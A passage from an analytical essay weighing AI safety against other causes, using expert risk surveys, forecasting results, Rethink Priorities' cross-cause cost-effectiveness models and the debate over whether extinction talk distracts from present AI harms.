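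The experts counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths (about one in 8,000 people worldwide), more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a cyberattack costing more than $100 billion could therefore give a high probability without expecting anyone to die. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance of dangerous weapons capabilities or "mass harm that could kill millions", but left out that financial losses alone could qualify. The 21.5% is not a probability of extinction, so multiplying it by 8 billion lives would not give the expected number of deaths.

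The estimates may also be high because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, and specialists often think their own subject is especially dangerous. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. When all the experts chose their top three concerns from the full list, no more than 27% chose any one risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, and dangerous capabilities tied for fourth with the loss of a shared sense of reality.

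This study helps rank the risks of AI only against one another, and mainly by scale. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which countermeasures would work or what they would cost, but they did ask for a second set of estimates that assumed governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. Under that assumption, the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and the chance from misalignment fell by eight percentage points to 9%. A larger drop could mean that a risk is easier to reduce or only that it started higher, and the team says its design can't separate the two explanations.

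### AI against other catastrophes

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to comparing AI with the world's other dangers. Its members include AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of predicting events (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

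In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a panel estimated the chance that more than a tenth of the people alive would die within a five-year period, both from AI and from any cause. The panel made its estimates between 19 May and 10 June 2026, but the paper gives no sample size. It separates a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, from a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

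| Median expert's estimate | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | About 30% | About 67% |

The typical expert thinks that if progress is rapid, AI is a bigger catastrophic risk than everything else combined. This supports the claim that AI safety has the largest scale, at least among sudden disasters, but it doesn't show how much of the risk one more researcher could remove. The comparison also excludes problems that do great harm without killing a tenth of humanity in five years, such as malaria, which returns every year, or factory farming, whose victims aren't human.

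None of these surveys asked anyone to rank AI safety against malaria, climate change or poverty. The American foreign-policy think tank CFR (2026) surveyed 350 experts, whose top concerns included labour-market disruption, democratic backsliding and regulatory capture, but these were also concerns about AI.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's "global priority" statement in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. Kestin and Soares asked about the same statement at a Harvard talk on 11 March 2026, where Soares presented the argument of his book with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, agreement rose from 93% to 96%. High agreement is unsurprising in this group because they had chosen to attend a talk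 on the subject.

People can agree with that sentence without ranking AI against any other problem, and they can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports replies from 111 AI experts, 10% of those emailed. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, but neither answer shows how much money or effort the experts think the problem deserves.

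### How the wording moves the answers

AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The questions differed only in the cause or time period specified.

| Cause and period | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, at any time | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
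| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median estimate for loss of control was twice as high as the median for AI advances in general. That is too high to be consistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. Naming a specific route may have made the danger easier to imagine. The questions also combine extinction with disempowerment, and Grace accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, so it can't be converted directly into a number of deaths.

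Estimates of timing moved even more. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that they would be able to do every *occupation* that way by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates ought to be close. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the 69-year gap as a framing effect. Grace and colleagues are less sure, because the question about occupations came after others about particular jobs, and respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about tasks.

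The most extreme example comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, as described in Grace and colleagues' preprint. College graduates estimated the existential risk from AI under different prompts. Their estimates were almost a million times lower when they had to answer in the form "1 in X" after reading the odds of a few rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000).

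A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million. If the estimate were for the death of all 8 billion people, the expected number of deaths would fall from 400 million to 400. The ranking of AI safety among the world's problems could then depend on which version of the questionnaire people received.

Grace doubts that anything so drastic affected the AI researchers. Someone who believed the chance was one in a million would presumably have entered 0% or 1%, not 5%. The effect has appeared in only one study, as far as Grace knows, and researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of researchers who hadn't. These are good reasons not to discount every survey result so heavily. But the tiny odds in the examples may have lowered people's answers, just as a percentage scale may raise them, and nobody can check which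 answers are closer to the truth.

Errors can also arise when survey results are reported. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) pointed out that the experts had instead predicted what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. The institute later corrected its wording. The difference matters for the table of catastrophe estimates above because calculating a single figure for AI's share of the risk requires knowing how likely rapid progress is.

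### Experts against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. After four stages of deliberation, the groups still disagreed widely. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3% and specialists in general existential risk gave it 4.75%.

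The AI experts' estimate is roughly eight times the superforecasters', a difference large enough to change the order of 80,000 Hours' nearly tied top problems. But even a 0.38% chance that everyone now alive will die means about 30 million expected deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 generalist forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI risk later tried to work out what could bring their views closer. They looked for events in the next few years that would change their minds, but one of the best candidates would narrow a gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one. They agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or extinction, at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

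Much of the dispute is probably about when the danger will arrive. The timing greatly affects how much priority AI safety should get, because someone who expects the danger in 500 years can reasonably fund malaria nets now and leave AI safety to later generations.

### Whose forecasts have come true

The tournament took place before ChatGPT launched, and AI has since progressed faster than many forecasters expected. Kestin and Soares note that an AI system performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad over a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. AI benchmark results also exceeded most LEAP forecasters' near-term expectations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

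People who took a survey about AI progress in 2025 did better. They were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that the survey was meant to track the view that AI will soon automate AI research. The participants therefore probably followed the field closely, which may be why they did well.

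This record is a reason to treat the 0.38% from 2022 as out of date. If the superforecasters gave that low estimate partly because they expected slow progress, they should now raise it. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 five times as high with rapid progress as with slow, which suggests how much to raise it. The record doesn't show whether AI experts or superforecasters are better judges of AI, because LEAP's members include both.

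But a good record of predicting the speed of AI progress doesn't show that a forecaster is right about the other premises. Two people could predict every benchmark score correctly and still disagree about whether capable systems would seek power, as Thorstad and 80,000 Hours do. In the LEAP survey, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would push governments to act before a huge one. Skill at predicting test scores is little help with that question. Nobody can build up a record of forecasting extinction either, because survival is compatible with both a 5% and a 50% forecast, and nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction.

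Expertise in building AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, although it is central to the argument that AI systems would seek power. The least worried were also the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to read them. At the Harvard talk, 60% of those who knew only a little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk within about an hour. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs, though ten people are too few to prove much.

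Even a perfect forecast of AI risk would not be enough to rank AI safety against other problems, because it would not measure what the same money or effort would achieve elsewhere.

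## How the ranking changes with moral views and attitudes to risk

A donor with $1,000 could buy malaria nets, support a campaign to get hens out of cages, or pay part of an AI safety researcher's salary. Comparing the results requires a common unit, and most analysts use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Saving a toddler from malaria averts about 60 DALYs if the child then lives a normal life.

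Few people make such comparisons. Rethink Priorities, a US research charity, estimates that only 2% of the effective altruism movement's spending on prioritisation in 2025 went to comparing causes. The charity has done much of that work itself.

### Simulating a safety project

In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which estimates how many DALYs $1,000 would avert if spent on global health, animal welfare or reducing existential risk. For health charities, it starts from estimates by evaluators such as GiveWell. For animals, the user enters how many there are, what share of them a project would reach, how much it would improve their lives and what it would cost. The model then reduces the benefit to account for the chance that the species feels nothing and for the fact that its capacity for welfare may be smaller than a person's. For existential risk,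 the main inputs are the yearly chance of extinction, the fraction of that risk the project would remove, the chance that the project does nothing or backfires, and the number of people who would live afterwards. Nobody knows most of these numbers, so the user enters a range of likely values for each.

The computer draws a random value from each range, simulates some events by chance, such as whether a campaign succeeds or a catastrophe strikes, and calculates the result. It repeats this 150,000 times and reports the spread of results and their average.

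For a safety project, nearly all of those results are zero. Suppose a project lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9%. In 100,000 runs, humanity survives 98,000 times without needing the project and dies out 1,900 times despite it. The project changes the outcome in the remaining 100 runs, or one in a thousand, and all of its average value comes from those runs.

The default AI project in the 2023 model cost $8–28 billion. It had a 97.3% chance of achieving nothing and, if it did have an effect, a 70% chance that the effect was good. It made no difference in more than 99.6% of runs, but it still averted an average of 154 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 21 for a health charity that meets GiveWell's standard and 719 for work on chickens. The most extreme 0.1% of runs accounted for about four-fifths of the AI project's average.

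By default, the model covers only the next thousand years. If the user extends that period, the average result depends mostly on how long humanity lasts and how fast it settles other star systems, and hardly at all on how good each life is. The average can then be positive in one batch of 150,000 runs and negative in the next, depending on whether the batch happens to include a few enormous successes or failures. Rethink Priorities found that a stable average required billions of runs.

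Even a stable answer could be badly wrong, because the model draws each input independently. If safety projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest, their expected value could be hugely negative. Rethink Priorities itself calls the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

### How much risk $1 billion must remove

A much simpler calculation gives the cut in extinction risk that would make AI safety as good a use of money as a health charity, counting only people alive now. At $3,000 a life, the figure in 80,000 Hours' career guide, $1 billion saves about 333,000 lives. There are 8 billion people, so the same money spent on safety has to lower the chance that everyone dies by:

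333,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.000042

That is 0.0042 percentage points, or about one chance in 24,000. Researchers usually use basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and in those units safety breaks even at 0.42 per $1 billion.

Counting years of life instead of lives makes the target harder to reach. If a child saved from malaria gains 60 years and the average person alive today has 40 left, the target rises to 0.63 basis points. If extinction is two decades away and people alive today would lose only 25 years each on average, it rises to 1 basis point.

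For someone who puts the risk from AI at 5%, reducing it by 1 basis point removes only a five-hundredth of the danger. Rethink Priorities cites an estimate by the forecaster Eli Lifland that work on existential and other catastrophic risks saves lives in the near term for $125 to $1,250 each. Those costs correspond to reducing the risk by 10 basis points and 1 basis point per $1 billion. Even at $1,250 per life, the work would save 2.4 times as many lives per dollar as the health charity. But Lifland was using rough figures that people in the field commonly assume, and nobody knows how to measure how much the last $1 billion changed the risk. He also thought that putting existential risk ahead of health and animals probably requires giving some weight to future generations.

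### Twelve imaginary projects

In a companion study to the model, Laura Duffy, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, counted only people who will live in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until our great-great-grandchildren die. She considered twelve possible outcomes of spending $100 million to reduce existential risk. They differ in the chance that the project has any effect (20% or 90%), the chance that the effect is good (55% or 90%), how much harm the project does if it backfires, and how much good it does if it works.

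| Use of the money | Expected cut in risk per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 11 | 567 basis points | 67,125 |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' moral weights | – | 1,132 |
| Scenario 7 | 7.2 | 844 |
| Scenario 6 | 3.2 | 374 |
| Scenario 4 | 1.6 | 188 |
| Scenario 3 | 0.8 | 88 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low moral weights | – | 73 |
| Scenario 2 | 0.3 | 47 |
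| Malaria nets | – | 19 |
| Scenario 1 | 0.2 | 13 |

In these results, each basis point per $1 billion is worth around 120 DALYs per $1,000, as you would expect if a population of 8 billion continued for 150 years. Safety therefore matches malaria nets at about 0.16 basis points. This is lower than the 0.42 above mainly because Duffy counts the next few generations. At 1.5 basis points, safety is ten times as good as nets. Because all the figures are so uncertain, Duffy draws no general conclusion from gaps smaller than tenfold.

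The twelve scenarios are assumptions, so they don't show how good a real AI safety project is. But Duffy ruled out three of them (10, 11 and 12) as implausible, because they remove far more risk per dollar than even optimistic researchers expect. Of the other nine, only scenario 1 does worse than nets. A reader who cares only about people and accepts expected value therefore has a fairly good case for preferring safety to nets.

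### What a hen is worth

That case gets much weaker if animals count morally. Duffy tried two sets of moral weights. The higher set came from Rethink Priorities' own research on how intensely different species can feel. In that set, hens' capacity for welfare averaged 0.29 of a person's, assuming hens are sentient, which Duffy thought about 90% likely. In the lower set, it was between 0.01 and 0.04.

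With the higher weights, cage-free campaigns beat all nine scenarios that Duffy didn't rule out. With the lower weights, seven of the nine beat the campaigns, though the campaigns still do almost four times as much good as nets. To match the campaigns, safety work would have to reduce risk by about 9 basis points per $1 billion under the higher weights and 0.6 under the lower ones. The weights matter even more for a hypothetical project to reduce ammonia in shrimp farms, which scores 1,471 with the higher weights and 18.5 with the lower. This eightyfold drop comes entirely from a judgement about how much weight shrimps deserve.

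Neither set of weights is extreme, since plenty of people would give a hen less than a hundredth of a person's weight and some would give it more than a third. Someone who counts only the next few generations and claims that AI safety does the most good per dollar has to either give hens a low weight or believe that safety work is unusually effective.

### Discounting the future

Counting later generations raises the value of AI safety, but how much depends on whether their welfare counts for less because it comes later. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a life 500 years from now counts for about one twenty-thousandth of a life today. The whole future of a population that stays the same size forever is then worth only about 50 times its current year, so a million-year future adds little to the stakes.

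Longtermists generally reject this kind of discount, since a person's pain seems no less bad if it happens in 2500. But Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains the charity's current approach, describes two other reasons to discount. These are "wash-out", the chance that a project's effects fade, and "cluelessness", the chance that our guesses about whether distant effects are good or bad are arbitrary. The charity sets a separate factor for each over six periods, the last beginning in 500 years.

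Duffy explained, in a discussion on Rethink Priorities' announcement of a new fund, that giving the distant future any weight meaningfully above zero produces very large scores for work on catastrophic risks. Someone who gives it even 1% of full weight could therefore rank causes more like a committed longtermist than like someone who gives it none. The calculation for people alive today hardly changes, because the benefits of both bed nets and AI safety work fall within a lifetime.

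### Three kinds of risk aversion

Many people would rather save 10 lives for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 1,000, although the expected value is the same. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* distinguishes three reasons for such caution. A donor may dislike the risk of making no difference or doing harm. They may distrust bets whose odds are poorly known. Or they may care most about avoiding the worst states of the world, regardless of who prevents them.

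The next table shows Duffy's calculations of how each attitude changes the scores, per $1,000 and rounded to one significant figure. Scenario 6 is a reliable project, with a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that any effect is good. Scenario 9 is a long shot that removes more risk on average but has only a 20% chance of having an effect, and a 45% chance that any effect is harmful.

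| | Expected value | Averse to making no difference | Averse to unclear odds | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weights | 70 | 50 | 40 | 80 |
| Scenario 6 | 400 | 60 | 300 | 50 |
| Scenario 9 | 800 | −500 | −400 | 100 |

A negative score means the donor would rather do nothing. The long shot has twice the expected value of the reliable project, yet under two of the three attitudes to risk it is worse than keeping the money. This matters for AI because, as Hendrycks and Mazeika warned, safety work can speed up the development of dangerous systems.

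The last column is odd because fear of the worst outcomes ought to favour preventing extinction, yet scenario 6 falls from about twenty times as good as nets to two or three times. Rethink Priorities writes that this attitude raises the value of existential-risk work relative to other causes. Perhaps the charity meant that such work does better under this attitude than under the others, which is true of the long shot.

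Aversion to making no difference is the hardest of the three to defend. Suppose a thousand donors can each either save one life for certain or fund a separate project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If they all choose the certain option, so that each has personally made a difference, they save 1,000 lives. If they all fund the riskier projects, they save 10,000 on average, and almost certainly more than 1,000. This argument is weaker for AI safety because it depends on the projects succeeding or failing independently. Donors to AI safety are mostly betting on the same event, so if it goes badly they will all have failed together.

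### Tiny chances of vast value

Expected value also has a strange consequence, since a large enough prize can make up for any fall in the odds. *Causes and uncertainty* gives the example of a stranger who claims magical powers and promises you an astronomical reward tomorrow in return for your wallet today. You think the claim is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, handing over the wallet still has the higher expected value. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging.

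Fanaticism is the view that, for any good you could have for certain, a tiny chance of something sufficiently better is worth more. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defended it in a 2022 paper, *In Defense of Fanaticism*. One argument starts with the judgment that a 99% chance of saving a million lives seems better than saving one life for sure. Cutting that chance by another hundredth of its value seems worth it if the number of lives again goes up enormously. After 2,000 such steps, you would be giving up the certainty of saving one life for about a one in 500 million chance of saving a vast number. To reject that trade, you have to say that at some step a slight drop in the odds mattered more than any increase in the number of lives.

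Wilkinson's other argument concerns lives that nobody can affect. You don't know how well people lived in ancient India, and this adds uncertainty to the total value of the world. Wilkinson shows that, with the right kind of uncertainty, someone who rejects fanaticism may have to prefer the long shot now even though they know they would prefer the sure thing whatever they learned about ancient India, which seems irrational.

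The philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell replied that the principle behind this second argument is inconsistent with fanaticism. For a fanatic, some lotteries are better than every prize they contain, because there is always a chance of a bigger prize. If a fanatic holds a ticket for one such lottery, then whatever it pays, they would rather have had an unopened ticket for a separate lottery of the same kind. Wilkinson's principle therefore implies that the second ticket is better than the first. The same reasoning implies that the first is better than the second, which is a contradiction. So the argument from ancient India fails, though the argument from small steps remains.

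The case for AI safety doesn't depend on fanaticism if the break-even calculation for living people is roughly right. A one-in-24,000 chance of saving everyone is small, but people wear seat belts on trips with a much smaller chance of a fatal crash. Ignoring small chances also leads to implausible conclusions. Someone who ignored everything below one in 10,000 would see no value in a $1 billion donation that removed 0.42 basis points of risk, but great value in ten such donations made together. The largest claims for AI safety depend on multiplying a small chance of changing the outcome by a small chance that humanity goes on to fill the galaxy, so someone who rejects fanaticism can reasonably set them aside.

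### Dividing money among moral outlooks

A donor may be unsure how much hens and the far future matter, and how much risk to accept. Many philosophers would give every plausible view some influence, in proportion to how likely they think it is to be correct, rather than follow only the most plausible view on each question. Even the most plausible view may have only a 40% chance of being right.

If a donor is unsure which moral outlook is right, the obvious way to rank causes is to multiply each outlook's scores by its probability and add them up. An outlook with much larger scores can then decide the ranking even if the donor thinks it is probably mistaken. Suppose the donor assigns 90% probability to an outlook that scores malaria nets at 20 and AI safety at zero, and 10% to one that scores AI safety at a million and nets at zero. Nets get 18 points and AI safety gets 100,000, so all the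 money goes to AI safety.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining methods, which treat the outlooks like delegates in a parliament who must agree on a budget. In Nash bargaining, the donor picks the split that maximises the product of the delegates' gains, with each gain raised to the power of the probability of that delegate's outlook. In the example, this gives 90% to nets and 10% to AI safety, and the split would stay the same if the second outlook's scores were multiplied by a thousand.

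Bargaining therefore protects donors from extreme outlooks, but it does so by ignoring how much is at stake. If the 10% outlook is right, the donor has given up nearly all the good they could have done. Every method has problems like this, so Rethink Priorities uses several and averages the results.

Some moral views don't fit this scheme. According to contractualism, morality is about what we can justify to each person our actions affect. On this view, a child who will otherwise die of malaria has a stronger complaint than any of eight billion people who each face a slightly higher risk. Rethink Priorities concludes that contractualism favours the surest health programmes over work on existential risk, even where that work has a higher expected value.

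### The Cross-Cause Fund

On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) began applying these methods to donations through its Cross-Cause Fund, which pools the money and passes it on to specialist funds. At launch it supported eight: two for global health (one of them devoted to lead poisoning), three for animals, and one each for nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI.

The charity estimates how much good each fund does with extra money and how quickly that declines as the fund grows. It scores every fund under 14 worldviews, which combine moral weights, time discounts and attitudes to risk. Five of them, with 30% of the total probability, give no weight to anything more than a century away. The model then allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score each time it receives money. The charity used nine methods of combining the worldviews at launch and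 now uses six.

The launch allocation gave 46% to animal welfare. Global health, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI shared the other 54%, so AI safety got far less than the dominant share its potential scale might suggest. Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund* reports that the first round paid out more than $700,000 according to the recommended split.

Rethink Priorities attributes the large share for animals to their numbers, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than a fall in catastrophic risk. Estimates of those effects can still be imprecise. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund*, Duffy explained how the charity estimated that one group's cage-free campaigns help about 10 hens per dollar. It took an estimate based on the group's own figures, multiplied it by 6 to 15 because campaigns speed up reform, and cut the result by 70% because new money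 probably achieves less than old. It then averaged this with an outside estimate. Duffy called the 70% "a rough guess". Still, the final figure of about 10 cents a hen is close to the nine cents that 80,000 Hours gives.

Nick Laing, a commenter on the launch announcement, argued that the team behind the model should have been more balanced because the project involved so many subjective choices. Laing said that half of the researchers had strongly advocated for animal welfare and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. Laing also pointed out that the charity's chief executive had once helped run the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which received 13% of the money.

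The chief executive, Marcus Davis, replied that Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, began in global health research, and Davis had started a global health charity. Davis asked critics to identify specific mistakes instead. Laing's assumption was natural, since Rethink Priorities describes the project team as "drawn mostly from" its Worldview Investigations Team, whose members Laing had listed, and one other group. But Laing had asked Anthropic's Claude to rank the researchers' interests from their public work. This is a crude test, because people who compare causes will often have written about animals, since animals raise the hard questions of comparison.

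The charity's public quiz, the Donor Compass, runs the same model on a user's own values. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, made the kind of specific criticism that Davis wanted, about the quiz's settings for animals. Apart from "only humans matter", the lowest setting gave a shrimp 0.1% of a person's moral weight, while someone who went by the number of neurons would give it about a millionth. Davis agreed that more low settings could be valuable, and directed people with detailed views to the advanced version. The quiz's settings don't determine the fund's own split, but they give modest support to Laing's worry, because they suggest it was easy for the designers to overlook the common view that shrimps count for almost nothing.

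If the charity is biased, it isn't obviously biased against AI. It has received grants from Longview Philanthropy, which runs the AI and nuclear funds on the list, and from two of the animal funders. Davis reports that people from all three camps accuse the charity of favouring the others.

### Whether short timelines make other causes pointless

Some people argue that if superintelligence could arrive within a few years, nothing except AI is worth working on. They may mean that AI *outweighs* other causes. Malaria nets would then save as many lives as ever, so they wouldn't be pointless, but AI safety would do more good. Or they may mean that AI *undercuts* other causes, so that the nets themselves achieve little and could be pointless.

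Work on malaria and factory farming may still be worthwhile now, even though optimists about AI expect an aligned superintelligence to solve both problems soon. A malaria net lasts about three years, so someone who expects superintelligence in five can buy nets today and get their full benefit before it arrives. A new medical school would lose much more of its value. Factory farming may also continue after superintelligence arrives, because AI could make farms more profitable as well as making meat substitutes cheap, and people might refuse to eat the substitutes.

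How much the risk of an AI catastrophe reduces the value of nets depends on its probability. Suppose a saved child gains 60 years of life, or only five if AI kills everyone. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, the expected gain is 54.5 years. With Irving's 50%, it is 32.5 years. Nets therefore keep more than half of their value even at his estimate, contrary to the pessimists' claim that they are useless because the children they save will die anyway.

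The Cross-Cause Fund's model included a discount for all this. At launch it cut the value of everything except AI safety by 40%, a figure Davis chose after informally asking several people, some of them at AI companies. A cut of that size would raise the cost of saving a life from $3,000 to $5,000 and lower the break-even point for AI safety from 0.42 to 0.25 basis points, a small change compared with the 65-fold gap between Duffy's scenarios 1 and 7. Davis reported that even a 90% discount didn't move much more money to AI, partly because someone whose worldview is to avoid long shots would still avoid them however poor the alternatives became.

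A uniform discount is also too simple. Davis noted that some of the worst outcomes from AI involve engineered pandemics, so stockpiles of protective equipment might become more useful as AI improves. The charity has since let users enter a separate multiplier for each fund, including multipliers greater than one. AI could also reduce the value of current AI safety work. OpenAI planned in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, and if such systems soon outperform people, much of today's human research will have mattered only for a short time.

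AI safety might still outweigh everything else, but short timelines both strengthen and weaken the case for it. An earlier catastrophe would harm more of the people alive today, but there would be less time for research to prevent it. A donor who expects superintelligence in three years should choose safety work that will produce results by then, for the same reason they would choose bed nets over a medical school.

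## Whether the claim draws attention away from other harms

People already use AI to make deepfake pornography and spread misinformation, and biased software affects decisions about people's lives. Some critics think talk of extinction takes attention, money and political effort away from dealing with these harms. This objection is mostly aimed at people who put loss of control first, since AI safety in the broad sense includes preventing today's harms too.

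### The objection from 2023 to 2025

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected to the words "global priority" in the Center for AI Safety's open letter in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published the same day as the letter. They argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and that most of the signatories probably thought runaway AI was "a way off yet". They added that reckless or malicious people using AI could do the same damage much sooner. They also doubted that anyone who neglects present harms would be good at dealing with future ones.

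The editors of *Nature* also urged people that June to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the editors thought the doomsday story encourages an AI race between nations and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave a fuller account of how the distraction might happen in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Governments pass only so many laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders have to choose what to support. People also take cues from one another about what to worry about. Richards and colleagues supported some research on extinction from AI, but they didn't want governments to give it the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

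Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against harmful uses of AI, said in October 2023 that putting hypothetical existential harms ahead of existing ones diverts resources and legislators' attention. In her interview with Strickland, *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said she worried about AI systems that "kill people slowly" by cutting off health care, housing and economic opportunity.

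Two articles from 2025 argue for putting present harms ahead of existential risk, and differ mainly in how much they concede. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions* for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They accept that work on near and distant risks could in theory help each other, but think this stops once people multiply a small chance of extinction by a vast number of future lives, because the result outweighs any present harm. *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, a milder commentary from the American think tank Brookings, recommends that researchers and policymakers spend most of their time on more urgent harms and return to existential risk as general intelligence gets closer.

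These objections all need both an empirical claim, that attention to extinction takes attention away from present harms, and a normative claim, that present harms should come first. Diverting attention from present harms could be justified if extinction were a real and more urgent threat. And even if extinction research were worthless, it would take nothing from work on present harms if its funders would not otherwise have supported that work.

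### What happens when people read about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk draws people's attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The participants were American, except for half of those in the second experiment, who were British. Some read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risk. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

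Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much impact they would have. Reading about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If this reading also distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen.

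| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about existential risk | Statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | Just short (p = 0.051) |
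| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

The second experiment's drop of 0.42 points is the only result that suggests distraction. The third experiment, which was larger, didn't reproduce it. Its published p-value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a drop that large. A simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would hardly matter.

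The paper's title is still a little stronger than its evidence. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems. Participants saw five headlines once, far less exposure than years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people score two dangers equally high, whereas a minister has to divide limited time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

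Talk of extinction may not have held the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that it had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They wrote ten months before Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought a surge of public interest, so neither their work nor the experiments show the effects of attention on that scale.

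### Laws, money and research staff

Swoboda and colleagues looked for signs that institutions had neglected present harms, and found few. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the open letter, dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. The UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 gives the objection more support, because three of its four discussions of risk related to existential risk. The organisers replied that national governments and existing international processes were the right places to deal with present harms.

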